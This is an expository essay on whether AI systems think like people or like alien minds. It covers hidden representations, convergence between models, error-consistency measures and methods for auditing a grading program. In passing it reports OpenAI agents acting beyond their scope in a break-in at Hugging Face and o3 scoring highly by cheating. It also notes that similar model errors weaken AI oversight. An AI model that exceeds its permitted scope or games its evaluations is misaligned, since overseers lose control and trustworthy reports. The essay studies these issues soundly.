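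For origin and abilities, they cite *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). He writes that the intelligence produced by scaling deep learning "is not directly comparable to human intelligence". It can become very useful or very dangerous if it surpasses people in enough ways, even without matching them in all. He also writes that "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default", or that it generalises from those principles as people do, because it comes from a different process. Apart from the title, he uses "alien" only once, when he warns of "an alien intellect exceeding our own".

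Pachocki's example of poor generalisation is the break-in at Hugging Face. The OpenAI agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. This looks like a shortcut, since the agents seem to have learned a narrower rule than the intended one. It isn't obviously alien, though, because people also follow the wording of a rule and ignore its purpose.

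To discuss goals, Pierucci and colleagues draw on Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters and that further training selects one of them, a helpful assistant. If so, people could discuss the assistant's goals in ordinary psychological terms. Marks and colleagues also describe a rival hypothesis, in which the underlying model is itself an agent that only plays the assistant and might have "alien or inscrutable" goals.

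Artiles and colleagues look for "alien" ideas, meaning research directions that make scientific sense but that existing groups of researchers would be unlikely to come up with. Scientists can understand such an idea once somebody has written it down.

Pierucci and colleagues are most interested in internal distinctions. They call a distinction a "xeno-representation" if a model makes and uses it but people have no adequate concept for it. Researchers might know where it occurs in the model and what altering it does, and still be unable to say what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of an internal feature that responds to a deceptive promise, to a musical cadence that goes somewhere unexpected, and to a late step in a computer program that changes the result. A person would describe all three as violations of expectation, but the model might be grouping them by a more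 precise property. All the xeno-representations they describe are hypothetical.

### More properties than descriptions

They offer a mathematical argument that such distinctions can exist. A network's internal state at any moment is a list of numbers. A property is any set of states, such as all the states in which the network is about to answer "cow". If there are N possible states, there are 2<sup>N</sup> properties, because each state can be in the set or out of it. A description is a finite string of symbols.

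If the numbers can vary continuously, there are infinitely many states. One could still list all the finite descriptions as 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Cantor's theorem implies that the properties are too numerous to list this way, so some of them have no finite description.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has finitely many states, and a list of states can describe any property. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say the gap then concerns the length of the descriptions. Even a tiny network has more properties than there are short descriptions. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 states and so 2<sup>1024</sup> properties, a number with 309 digits. The number of texts of up to 100 characters, using 26 letters and a space, has 144 digits.

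But nobody thinks that ten switches have concepts beyond human understanding. The same calculation applies to a pocket calculator or a human brain. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that play no part in anything the system does. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and they treat it as an open empirical question whether trained models use any distinction that people cannot grasp. The infinite version of the argument is even less relevant to trained models, because a model's weight file is a finite description of everything it computes. That description is far too long for a person to follow, so people might still be unable to grasp some of the model's distinctions in practice.

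Finding an alien structure in a model would take three kinds of evidence. The same internal structure would have to turn up across many contexts, altering it would have to change the model's behaviour in a specific way, and attempts to label it would have to keep failing. Pierucci and colleagues suspect that researchers rarely find such structures because they look for familiar ones. For instance, a researcher who wants to find where a model represents sentiment starts with sentences already labelled by sentiment. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of examples as proof that none exist, but it is not evidence that any do. Pierucci and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers may later be able to label a structure they cannot label now.

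### Limits that shape human thinking

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) gives a more ordinary reason to expect differences. A person has less than a million hours to learn, has one brain of fixed capacity, and cannot copy its contents into another. Machines need not have these limits. The language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Griffiths estimates that a person would have to talk nonstop for more than 5,000 years to produce that many words. Engineers can also add computers, or copy what one system has learned into another.

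Griffiths derives several features of human thought from these limits. Someone who has to learn to recognise tigers from very few examples needs strong inductive biases, whereas an engineer can often collect more data. Limited computation makes it useful to break a problem into parts.

Computers have found the shortest solution from every position of the Rubik's cube, which never takes more than 20 moves, but these solutions have little structure and fill a huge table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but they work through subgoals, such as completing one side, and their methods fit in a short booklet. Similarly, Go experts have found some moves by AI programs alien because they could see no subgoal behind them. The programs had chosen those moves for a small expected advantage many moves later.

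The same reasoning applies to heuristics. Take-the-best does well when examples are scarce, and the people in *Feature blindness* probably missed some cues because they could not hold enough colours in mind. A machine with more data and memory has less need to ignore information.

Some of machines' strange errors come from limits that people don't have. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give the example of arithmetic. Language models process text in tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. This makes sums like 100100100 + 999999 difficult for them, and they do much better when researchers reduce the tokenization problem. A language model also does only a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes, so it can't solve many problems that take several steps unless it writes out its working. These errors look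 odd to people, who read digits one at a time, but someone who knows about the limits can predict them.

Griffiths's argument explains why people simplify, but not why networks do. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, the network relied on the easy cue even though it had enough examples to learn the correct rule. People and networks can therefore simplify for different reasons and still learn the same shortcut, as when both memorised digits in the experiment with rings of pictures.

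### Shared text and converging models

The simplest reason to expect language models to resemble people is that they learn mostly from what people have written. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that the resemblance may extend beyond style. People write for reasons, and a model that captures those reasons can predict the next word better, so training on prediction may push a model towards something like human aims. This argument is plausible, but it applies less well to networks trained only on pictures and labels, where many of the shortcuts in this debate are found.

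Picture models and language models may still come to represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that the internal representations of these models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models become more capable. A representation here is the list of numbers that a network turns an input into.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested this again in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, using 1,024 pictures and their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared the representations in 204 pairs of models. Some measures were global, comparing the arrangement of all the items at once. Others were local. One takes the ten pictures nearest to each picture in the vision model and counts how many of their captions are also among the ten nearest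 to that first picture's caption in the language model.

Bigger models can look more alike by chance. Longer lists of numbers raise the global scores even when two representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, and models with more layers have more chances of a lucky match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions. They recalculated the score many times and set a threshold τ that shuffled data would rarely exceed, typically no more than 5% of the time. Then:

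calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (highest possible score − τ)

A negative result counts as 0. For instance, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 and a maximum of 1 becomes about 0.29.

After this correction, the correlation between a common global measure and language model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the local measure stayed near 0.85. More capable models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and see it as a refinement of the original.

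Researchers still dispute whether models also converge globally. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the trend may have vanished because of how the correction treats the best match over layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures also differ in what they compare. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including convergence with the human brain, "already overwhelming", but says nobody agrees on what the representations are converging to.

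Gröger and colleagues compared models only with other models, which is the main difficulty in applying their results to shortcuts. Two networks can agree closely with each other while both differ from people. Networks of different designs that learn from labels often misclassify the same adversarial examples, so they share patterns that people cannot see. They could also agree because they share a shortcut. If cows stand on grass in every collection of photographs, every model may learn to represent cows as similar to pasture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar concern, that what the hypothesis treats as genuine representation may be spurious correlation. Convergence between models is a good reason to expect one model to fail where another did, but a much weaker reason to expect it to fail where people do.

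### What a system does and what it can do

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability. In 2020, Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) summarises his point as a warning that the way researchers give a task to each group can hide what that group can do. Firestone and Zhou had used much the same reasoning to explain why people cannot find the gibbon in the altered panda.

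Performance can differ from competence in either direction. A student can pass an exam by cheating, or fail it from nerves despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, object that AI researchers nearly always apply the distinction in one direction. They are quick to suspect that a model's good score doesn't reflect real ability, but slow to ask whether a model that scores badly has the ability anyway.

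In one of their examples, Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

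Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network learned a general method while it still held memorised answers to its training sums, and these caused errors on new sums until further training removed them. So a network that fails an out-of-distribution test may already have learned the intended solution, but also a shortcut that interferes with it.

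Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. They would call a model competent if it added by a method that no person uses but that works for any numbers, but not if it only looked up memorised sums. Their test is how generally the method works. This agrees with the definition of a shortcut as a rule that fails when conditions change, whether or not it seems strange. The odd rules that models gave for ConceptARC puzzles were therefore shortcuts only if they would have produced wrong grids on other puzzles.

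Without some test, however, one could excuse any failure by appealing to a hidden competence. In the dispute over letter-string analogies, Millière and Rathkopf suggest that the altered alphabets required models to count positions, which the models did badly without running a program. If that is right, giving the models a way to count should restore their scores. But someone who uses such a model without a way to count will still get wrong answers. Competence helps predict what a developer could get a model to do by fixing something, but performance better predicts how the model will fail until then.

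### Comparing machines with actual people

Buckner complains that critics bias comparisons by holding machines to the standard of an idealised human who reasons soundly and does not take shortcuts. Hussain and colleagues also want humans and machines held to the same standard. When a model makes an error that seems too elementary for a thinking being, they recommend remembering that people are prone to many fallacies and illusions, and may not easily notice them in themselves.

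Ying and colleagues measured how far people are from one such ideal, the answer key. They collected 2,685 answers from 117 people to questions from nine benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, morals and social situations. On average, people agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. When they judged whether remarks were supportive or unsupportive, they agreed with it only 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was unsupportive according to the key, but people rated it 69.4 on average, on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

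Ying and colleagues chose these benchmarks because they involve judgement, so agreement would probably be higher in arithmetic. The 45% figure also seems to reflect a fault in the answer key more than a failure by the people. Still, a model that matched the key perfectly would be less like people than one that disagreed with it where people do. Ying and colleagues therefore distinguish human-level systems, which score as well as people, from human-like ones, which also share people's errors and uncertainty.

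The remedy is to test people whenever a claim is about people. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test pupils, and Gichoya and colleagues reported no such test of doctors.

### Giving too much credit

Correcting for a bias against machines can lead to the opposite mistake. Voudouris and colleagues warn against giving either too little credit or too much. Their example of too little is early studies that concluded dogs cannot keep track of a hidden object, because the dogs failed to find a reward that an experimenter had moved behind a screen inside a container. The container had distracted them, and other tests suggest that dogs do have the ability. Their examples of too much credit are the horse Clever Hans and image classifiers that do very well until somebody alters the pictures imperceptibly. Their conclusion that such classifiers rely mostly on superficial features like texture is too strong,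 since Burgert and colleagues found that even an older network needed local shape.

Mitchell also took the psychology of animals and infants as the model for her 2025 lecture at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Her "alien intelligences" include babies and animals as well as AI systems. In this sense, a mind is alien if researchers cannot assume that it works like their own. She showed photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seemed to be smiling. The baby was probably happy, but in a monkey that expression means terror, and the robot was running a program.

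Mitchell first advises researchers to recognise in themselves this habit of seeing human feelings and abilities in other things. Perhaps most importantly, they should doubt their own explanations and design control experiments to test the alternatives, which she thinks AI researchers largely neglect. They should also vary the questions, study how a system gets its answers, and consider whether something other than a lack of ability made it fail. Finally, they should study its errors and publish negative results. If a model scores 88%, researchers may learn more about how it works from the 12% it got wrong. She complains that reviewers at AI conferences often dismiss this kind of checking as "incremental".

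None of this advice depends on how human the system is, so people on both sides of the argument can use it. But control experiments can only test explanations that somebody has thought of, as the researchers who missed the bouncing circle learned. Studying errors can suggest explanations nobody had considered.

### Where the shortcuts fit

Most of the shortcuts that surprised people were alien only in the way that Artiles and colleagues' research ideas are. People had the concepts they needed but didn't think of the cue. Few would have guessed, for example, that a network could recognise an emergency department by its reversed blacks and whites, or a contradiction by the word "nobody".

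The evidence also supports Pachocki's more general point that machines may not generalise as people do. The best support comes from experiments that gave people and machines the same material, such as the coloured figures and the blurred mammograms. Those experiments also found some similarities, so they don't justify treating machines as alien in every respect.

Shortcuts are almost no evidence about whether a system has alien goals. A network that labels cows by the grass around them has learned a rule for labelling pictures, which doesn't show what it would pursue if it could act. The exploits by o3 are better evidence about goals, but getting a high score by cheating is a familiar goal among human students.

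The closest candidates for a distinction that humans have no concept of are the invisible patterns in photographs of frogs and whatever reveals a patient's race in an X-ray. People can't see either one, but they can have a concept of something they can't see, as physicists do of ultraviolet light. If someone traced the racial cue to a slight difference in how tissue absorbs X-rays, doctors would easily understand it. To show that humans have no concept of the cue, a researcher would have to find the feature inside the network, show that altering it changes the prediction, and then find that no physical or medical description of it holds up on new scans.

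## Whether knowledge of human errors predicts AI errors

A teacher who knows which exam questions her pupils got wrong can try to predict which ones a model will get wrong. Researchers can measure how accurate such predictions are, and this tests the similarity and alien views better than asking how strange machines are in general.

### Counting shared errors

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether two observers make the same mistakes. If each gets 80% of the items right, they may miss the same fifth or completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed a measure called error consistency. It counts how often two observers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong, and corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

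κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ (kappa) is 1 if the observers are always right and wrong on the same items, 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce, and negative if they tend to err on different items. The expected agreement depends on their accuracies, p₁ and p₂:

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Two observers who are each 80% accurate would be expected to agree by chance on 68% of the items, because both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they actually agree on 74%, κ is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19.

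Suppose two observers each get 20 of 100 items wrong. With a κ of 0.19, they share 7 of these errors, compared with the 4 expected by chance. If the first observer missed an item, the chance that the second also missed it is therefore 35%, up from 20% without that information. This improves the forecast, but 13 of the second observer's 20 errors are still on items that the first got right.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give another interpretation of κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. For two equally accurate observers, κ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce the same agreement, if it answered the rest independently. A κ of 0.19 therefore corresponds to copying about a fifth of the answers.

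Two observers can have a high κ and still work in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that use different methods but always produce the same list. Such a difference doesn't matter much for predicting failures, at least until conditions change.

### People and image networks

The 2020 study used the pictures from the dispute over texture, such as the aeroplane with the texture of clocks. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, and networks classified the same pictures. The last column of the table illustrates what each κ would mean for a forecaster if both observers got 20% of the items wrong, which was not the actual error rate.

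| Pair | κ | Chance that one errs where the other did |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 | 25% |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 | 25% |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 | 26% |
| Two people | 0.331 | 46% |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 | 77% |

Knowing one person's errors would have helped a little in predicting another person's, but hardly at all in predicting a network's. The best predictor of a network's errors was the errors of another network.

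CORnet-S is the most surprising case because its design, modelled on the brain, was no guide to its errors. Its developers called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. But it made nearly the same mistakes as ResNet-50, an ordinary network, and agreed with people slightly less than the 2012 network AlexNet did.

These pictures may exaggerate the gap, as Burgert and colleagues later criticised them. But they can't explain the whole gap, because people and networks also agreed little more often than expected by chance on line drawings. On silhouettes, the gap was smaller, and networks that did better on ordinary photographs made more human-like errors.

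Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, ran a much larger comparison, with 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of altered pictures. CLIP had the highest average κ with people, at 0.281, and ResNet-50 had 0.208. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was the most accurate model but had an average κ of only 0.169. It got 82.9% of the altered pictures right, compared with 70.8% for CLIP and 55.9% for ResNet-50.

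So a more accurate model doesn't necessarily make more humanlike errors. More accurate models did so on five of the 17 sets, including sketches and silhouettes, where people were still ahead of most models. On the other twelve, their errors were no more humanlike. Adversarial training even raised ResNet-50's κ with people while lowering its accuracy. The version without such training had a κ of 0.178 and an accuracy of 54.5%, compared with 0.240 and 50.1% for the most heavily trained version.

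### When a low kappa misleads

κ has a flaw that matters more as models improve. It cannot be high if one observer is much more accurate than the other. Suppose a person gets 80% of the items right and a model gets 95%, and the person also missed every item that the model missed. They agree on 85% of the items, and chance would give 77%, so κ is only 0.08 / 0.23, or about 0.35. Yet the person's errors are an excellent guide here, because an engineer who checked only those items would find every one of the model's mistakes.

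Klein and colleagues point out that in the 2021 data, accuracy differed more between people and models than between two people, so κ would have been lower for people and models for that reason alone. They recommend using pictures that people get right about half the time. With such pictures, κ measures only the share of copied answers, however accurate the model is.

The κ values are also noisy. Even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for a κ can be about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines that the 2021 study found. Klein and colleagues recalculated the results with confidence intervals and concluded that the gap is probably real but that many of the reported differences between models are not statistically significant. A κ that is a few hundredths higher is therefore not a good reason for an engineer to choose one vision model over another.

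*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the human data from 2021 with 31 models. It grouped the distortions by how hard people found them and left out pictures that people could not recognise, because errors on those pictures reveal little. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agree with each other. The ranking of models also changed with difficulty. Convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did on mildly distorted pictures, but less on badly distorted ones. Models trained on pictures and text together did well on both.

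They also checked whether both observers gave the same wrong answer on items they both got wrong. On mildly distorted pictures, several models came close to the human level on this measure. A blurred outline may suggest the same wrong object to people and networks. People might therefore be better at guessing which wrong answer a model will give than at guessing when it will fail.

Xu and colleagues argue that a model with human-like errors is easier to predict, and Ying and colleagues make a similar argument about AI systems that people work with. This is plausible, but κ can't establish it because κ only compares errors. The experiments in which people guessed a network's labels for strange pictures did test prediction, with modest results.

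### The newest language models

The newest image models in these studies, CLIP and BLIP, are several years old. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer systems, although it measured something different. It gave 50 language models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, the same 258 psychology experiments that people had done. Most of the experiments test common-sense judgments, such as how a physical event will turn out or how much blame someone deserves.

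For each experiment, the team compared the average human answers with the model's average answers over ten runs, using R², the squared correlation. R² is 1 if the two sets of averages rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. The last column shows how well the answers from one half of the human participants matched those from the other half.

| Material | Best model and people | People and people |
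|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

R² is the same in both directions, so people's average answers also account for roughly 59% of the variation in the best model's answers to text. Knowing how people respond therefore gives a fairly good idea of how that model responds. Larger and newer models matched people better, but improved much more slowly on this measure than on tests of mathematics, science and coding.

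This is the best recent evidence for the similarity view on language models, but it concerns answers rather than errors. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so a model can't get them wrong. The figures are also averages, and a single answer from a model is harder to predict than the average of ten.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

Most people decide whether to trust a model with one question by seeing how it answered another, not by consulting a list of human errors. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this habit works for judging people, because someone with one skill often has similar skills, but fails for AI. A model may solve an advanced mathematics problem and fail an elementary one, or answer a question correctly and then fail when somebody rewords it. The essay quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically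 worse than people." Later tests have weakened one of its main examples, the problem about the smaller kiwis.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people whether a question had been answered correctly and asked whether they now expected a right answer to a different question. People's expectations changed regularly enough that a program could learn to predict them. The researchers then examined how models would do on the questions that people with those expectations would choose to give them. Where mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on these questions than a less capable one.

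For example, suppose a weak model fails all the hard questions a user tries, so she trusts it with only 50 easy ones, and it gets 49 right. A strong model does well on the hard questions she tries, so she trusts it with all 100 of her questions. It gets 90 right, but its ten errors are scattered among easy and hard questions. If a right answer saves her $1 and a wrong one costs her $20, she gains $29 from the weak model and loses $110 from the strong one. If a wrong answer costs only $1, the strong model is the better choice. She wrongly assumed that a model that can do hard things will do easy things reliably, as a person usually would.

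Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature. They examined "difficulty concordance", the extent to which a model's failures fall on questions that people expect to be difficult, using tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models did fail more often on questions people found harder, as the similarity view predicts. But users could not count on a model to make no mistakes even on the easiest questions. Newer models declined fewer questions than older ones and gave more wrong answers instead, and people checking the answers often accepted wrong ones.

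These models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models make far fewer mistakes on simple sums. The results still suggest that, although human difficulty can help predict where a model will fail most often, it isn't safe to stop checking a model's answers just because people find the task easy.

### Forecasting from what a question demands

A forecaster can ask what a question requires instead of whether people would find it hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated questions on scales such as how much reasoning or specialised knowledge each one needs. They used a model's results on many rated questions to build a profile of its abilities. A program trained on the ratings and results predicted whether a model would succeed on individual new questions, including ones from unfamiliar tests.

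METR's time horizon works on a similar principle but measures only task length. Several scales can describe a model that is strong in one ability and weak in another, which looks jagged to someone who expects all its abilities to improve together. A person surprised that a model fails an "easy" question may have overlooked something the question requires.

This method falls between the two views. The scales describe demands in terms people understand, but forecasters weight them by measuring the model rather than by imagining a person in its place. The scales can only predict failures that depend on the demands somebody chose to rate. For instance, The Yale Review describes how GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. The publication date predicted its errors but has nothing to do with how hard a problem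 is, so a forecaster would have to think of adding it. The same is true of a photographer's tag or a hospital's metal token.

### Errors that models share

If human errors predict a model's errors poorly, another model's errors may predict them better. Geirhos and colleagues suggested in 2021 that networks make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same pictures. If so, changing a network's training pictures should reduce its agreement with ResNet-50 more than changing its design does. The table gives κ between an ordinary ResNet-50 and four other networks. "Stylised" pictures have the texture of a painting, and BagNet-9 can use only small local patches of a picture.

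| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Conflicting cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (different design, same pictures) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The prediction held for all five kinds of picture, though barely for silhouettes. The last two rows also fit the idea, since a flexible network such as the vision transformer can learn any shortcuts ResNet-50 learned, while BagNet-9 is too limited to learn some of them. But the table doesn't identify any shortcut, and networks with the same training might also share valid cues that happen to fail on the same distorted pictures.

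Two studies from 2025 found shared errors in language models too. Kim, Garg and colleagues reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models often give the same wrong answer, and that larger and more accurate models do so even when different companies built them. Goel and colleagues corrected for accuracy in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

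An engineer can use this by testing a new model on the known failures of older ones. The same fact makes one model a poor check on another. Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes in 100 yes-or-no decisions, and an equally accurate second model reviews those decisions. If κ between the two is 0.7, the second model repeats about 15 of the 20 mistakes and so misses them. A person who is just as accurate, but whose κ with the model is 0.07, repeats only about 5. People make different errors from machines, which makes machine errors hard for them to foresee but also makes them useful reviewers, provided they work out their own answer before looking at the model's.

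### An essay grader at a new school

The two views lead to different advice on how to check a system before trusting it. On the similarity view, an engineer should imagine how a lazy student would pass the test, remove the cue the student would use, and test again. On the alien view, the engineer should distrust such guesses, test the system on as many kinds of input as possible, and keep monitoring it in use.

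Suppose a school has trained an essay-grading program on its teachers' past grades, and a second school wants to use it. At the first school, long essays tended to get higher grades. So did essays from the advanced class, which happened to use a word processor that produced curly quotation marks, while everyone else's produced straight ones. The program has learned to reward both length and curly quotation marks, but nobody knows this.

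A teacher who follows the first piece of advice asks how a pupil with nothing to say would get a good mark. She thinks of padding, long words and repeating the question's phrases. For each trick, she prepares pairs of essays that make the same argument, such as a weak essay and a copy padded to twice its length. If the program gives the padded copy a higher mark, she has found a shortcut. This takes an afternoon, and she can do it before any pupil at the new school receives a grade.

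She would miss the quotation marks, because no pupil would expect them to raise a grade. The Yale Review mentions a similar real case, in which a network tended to call skin lesions malignant if the picture contained a ruler, and its trainers did not notice at first. Her fix for the padding might also fail, because if she hides the word count from the program, it can still estimate length from the number of paragraphs, much as Clever Hans could see around the small blinkers.

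Someone following the second piece of advice takes a random sample of essays from the new school and has teachers grade them without seeing the program's grades. He includes essays that look easy to grade, since the program may fail on those too. He compares the two sets of grades by class, topic, first language, word processor and anything else the school has recorded. This would reveal that the program gives pupils who use straight quotation marks grades that are too low, even if nobody could say why. He could also change details that should not matter, such as fonts and punctuation, and see whether any grades change.

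His method needs far more work. If the program misjudges 3% of essays, a sample of 50 has about a 22% chance of containing none of them. If he compares 40 groups and treats a result as a warning when it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, he should expect about two false alarms even if the program is perfect. He may also miss that the program rewards padding. If teachers at the new school reward length too, their marks will agree with the program's and the comparison will show no problem. The teacher's padded essays would expose it because she knows that the padding has not improved the argument.

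Suppose that in the spring, pupils discover that a certain closing paragraph always earns a high mark, and they share it. Any teacher could have predicted that pupils would look for a shortcut like this, as they do with tutoring software, but probably not which paragraph would work. Monthly samples would show the paragraph spreading, but only after some pupils had benefited from it.

Both methods could miss a single brilliant satirical essay that the program fails because it takes the argument literally. The teacher was thinking about weak pupils who get marks they don't deserve, and the random sample is unlikely to include that essay. The school would probably learn of the mistake only if the pupil complained, so pupils need a way to have a teacher reread their essays.
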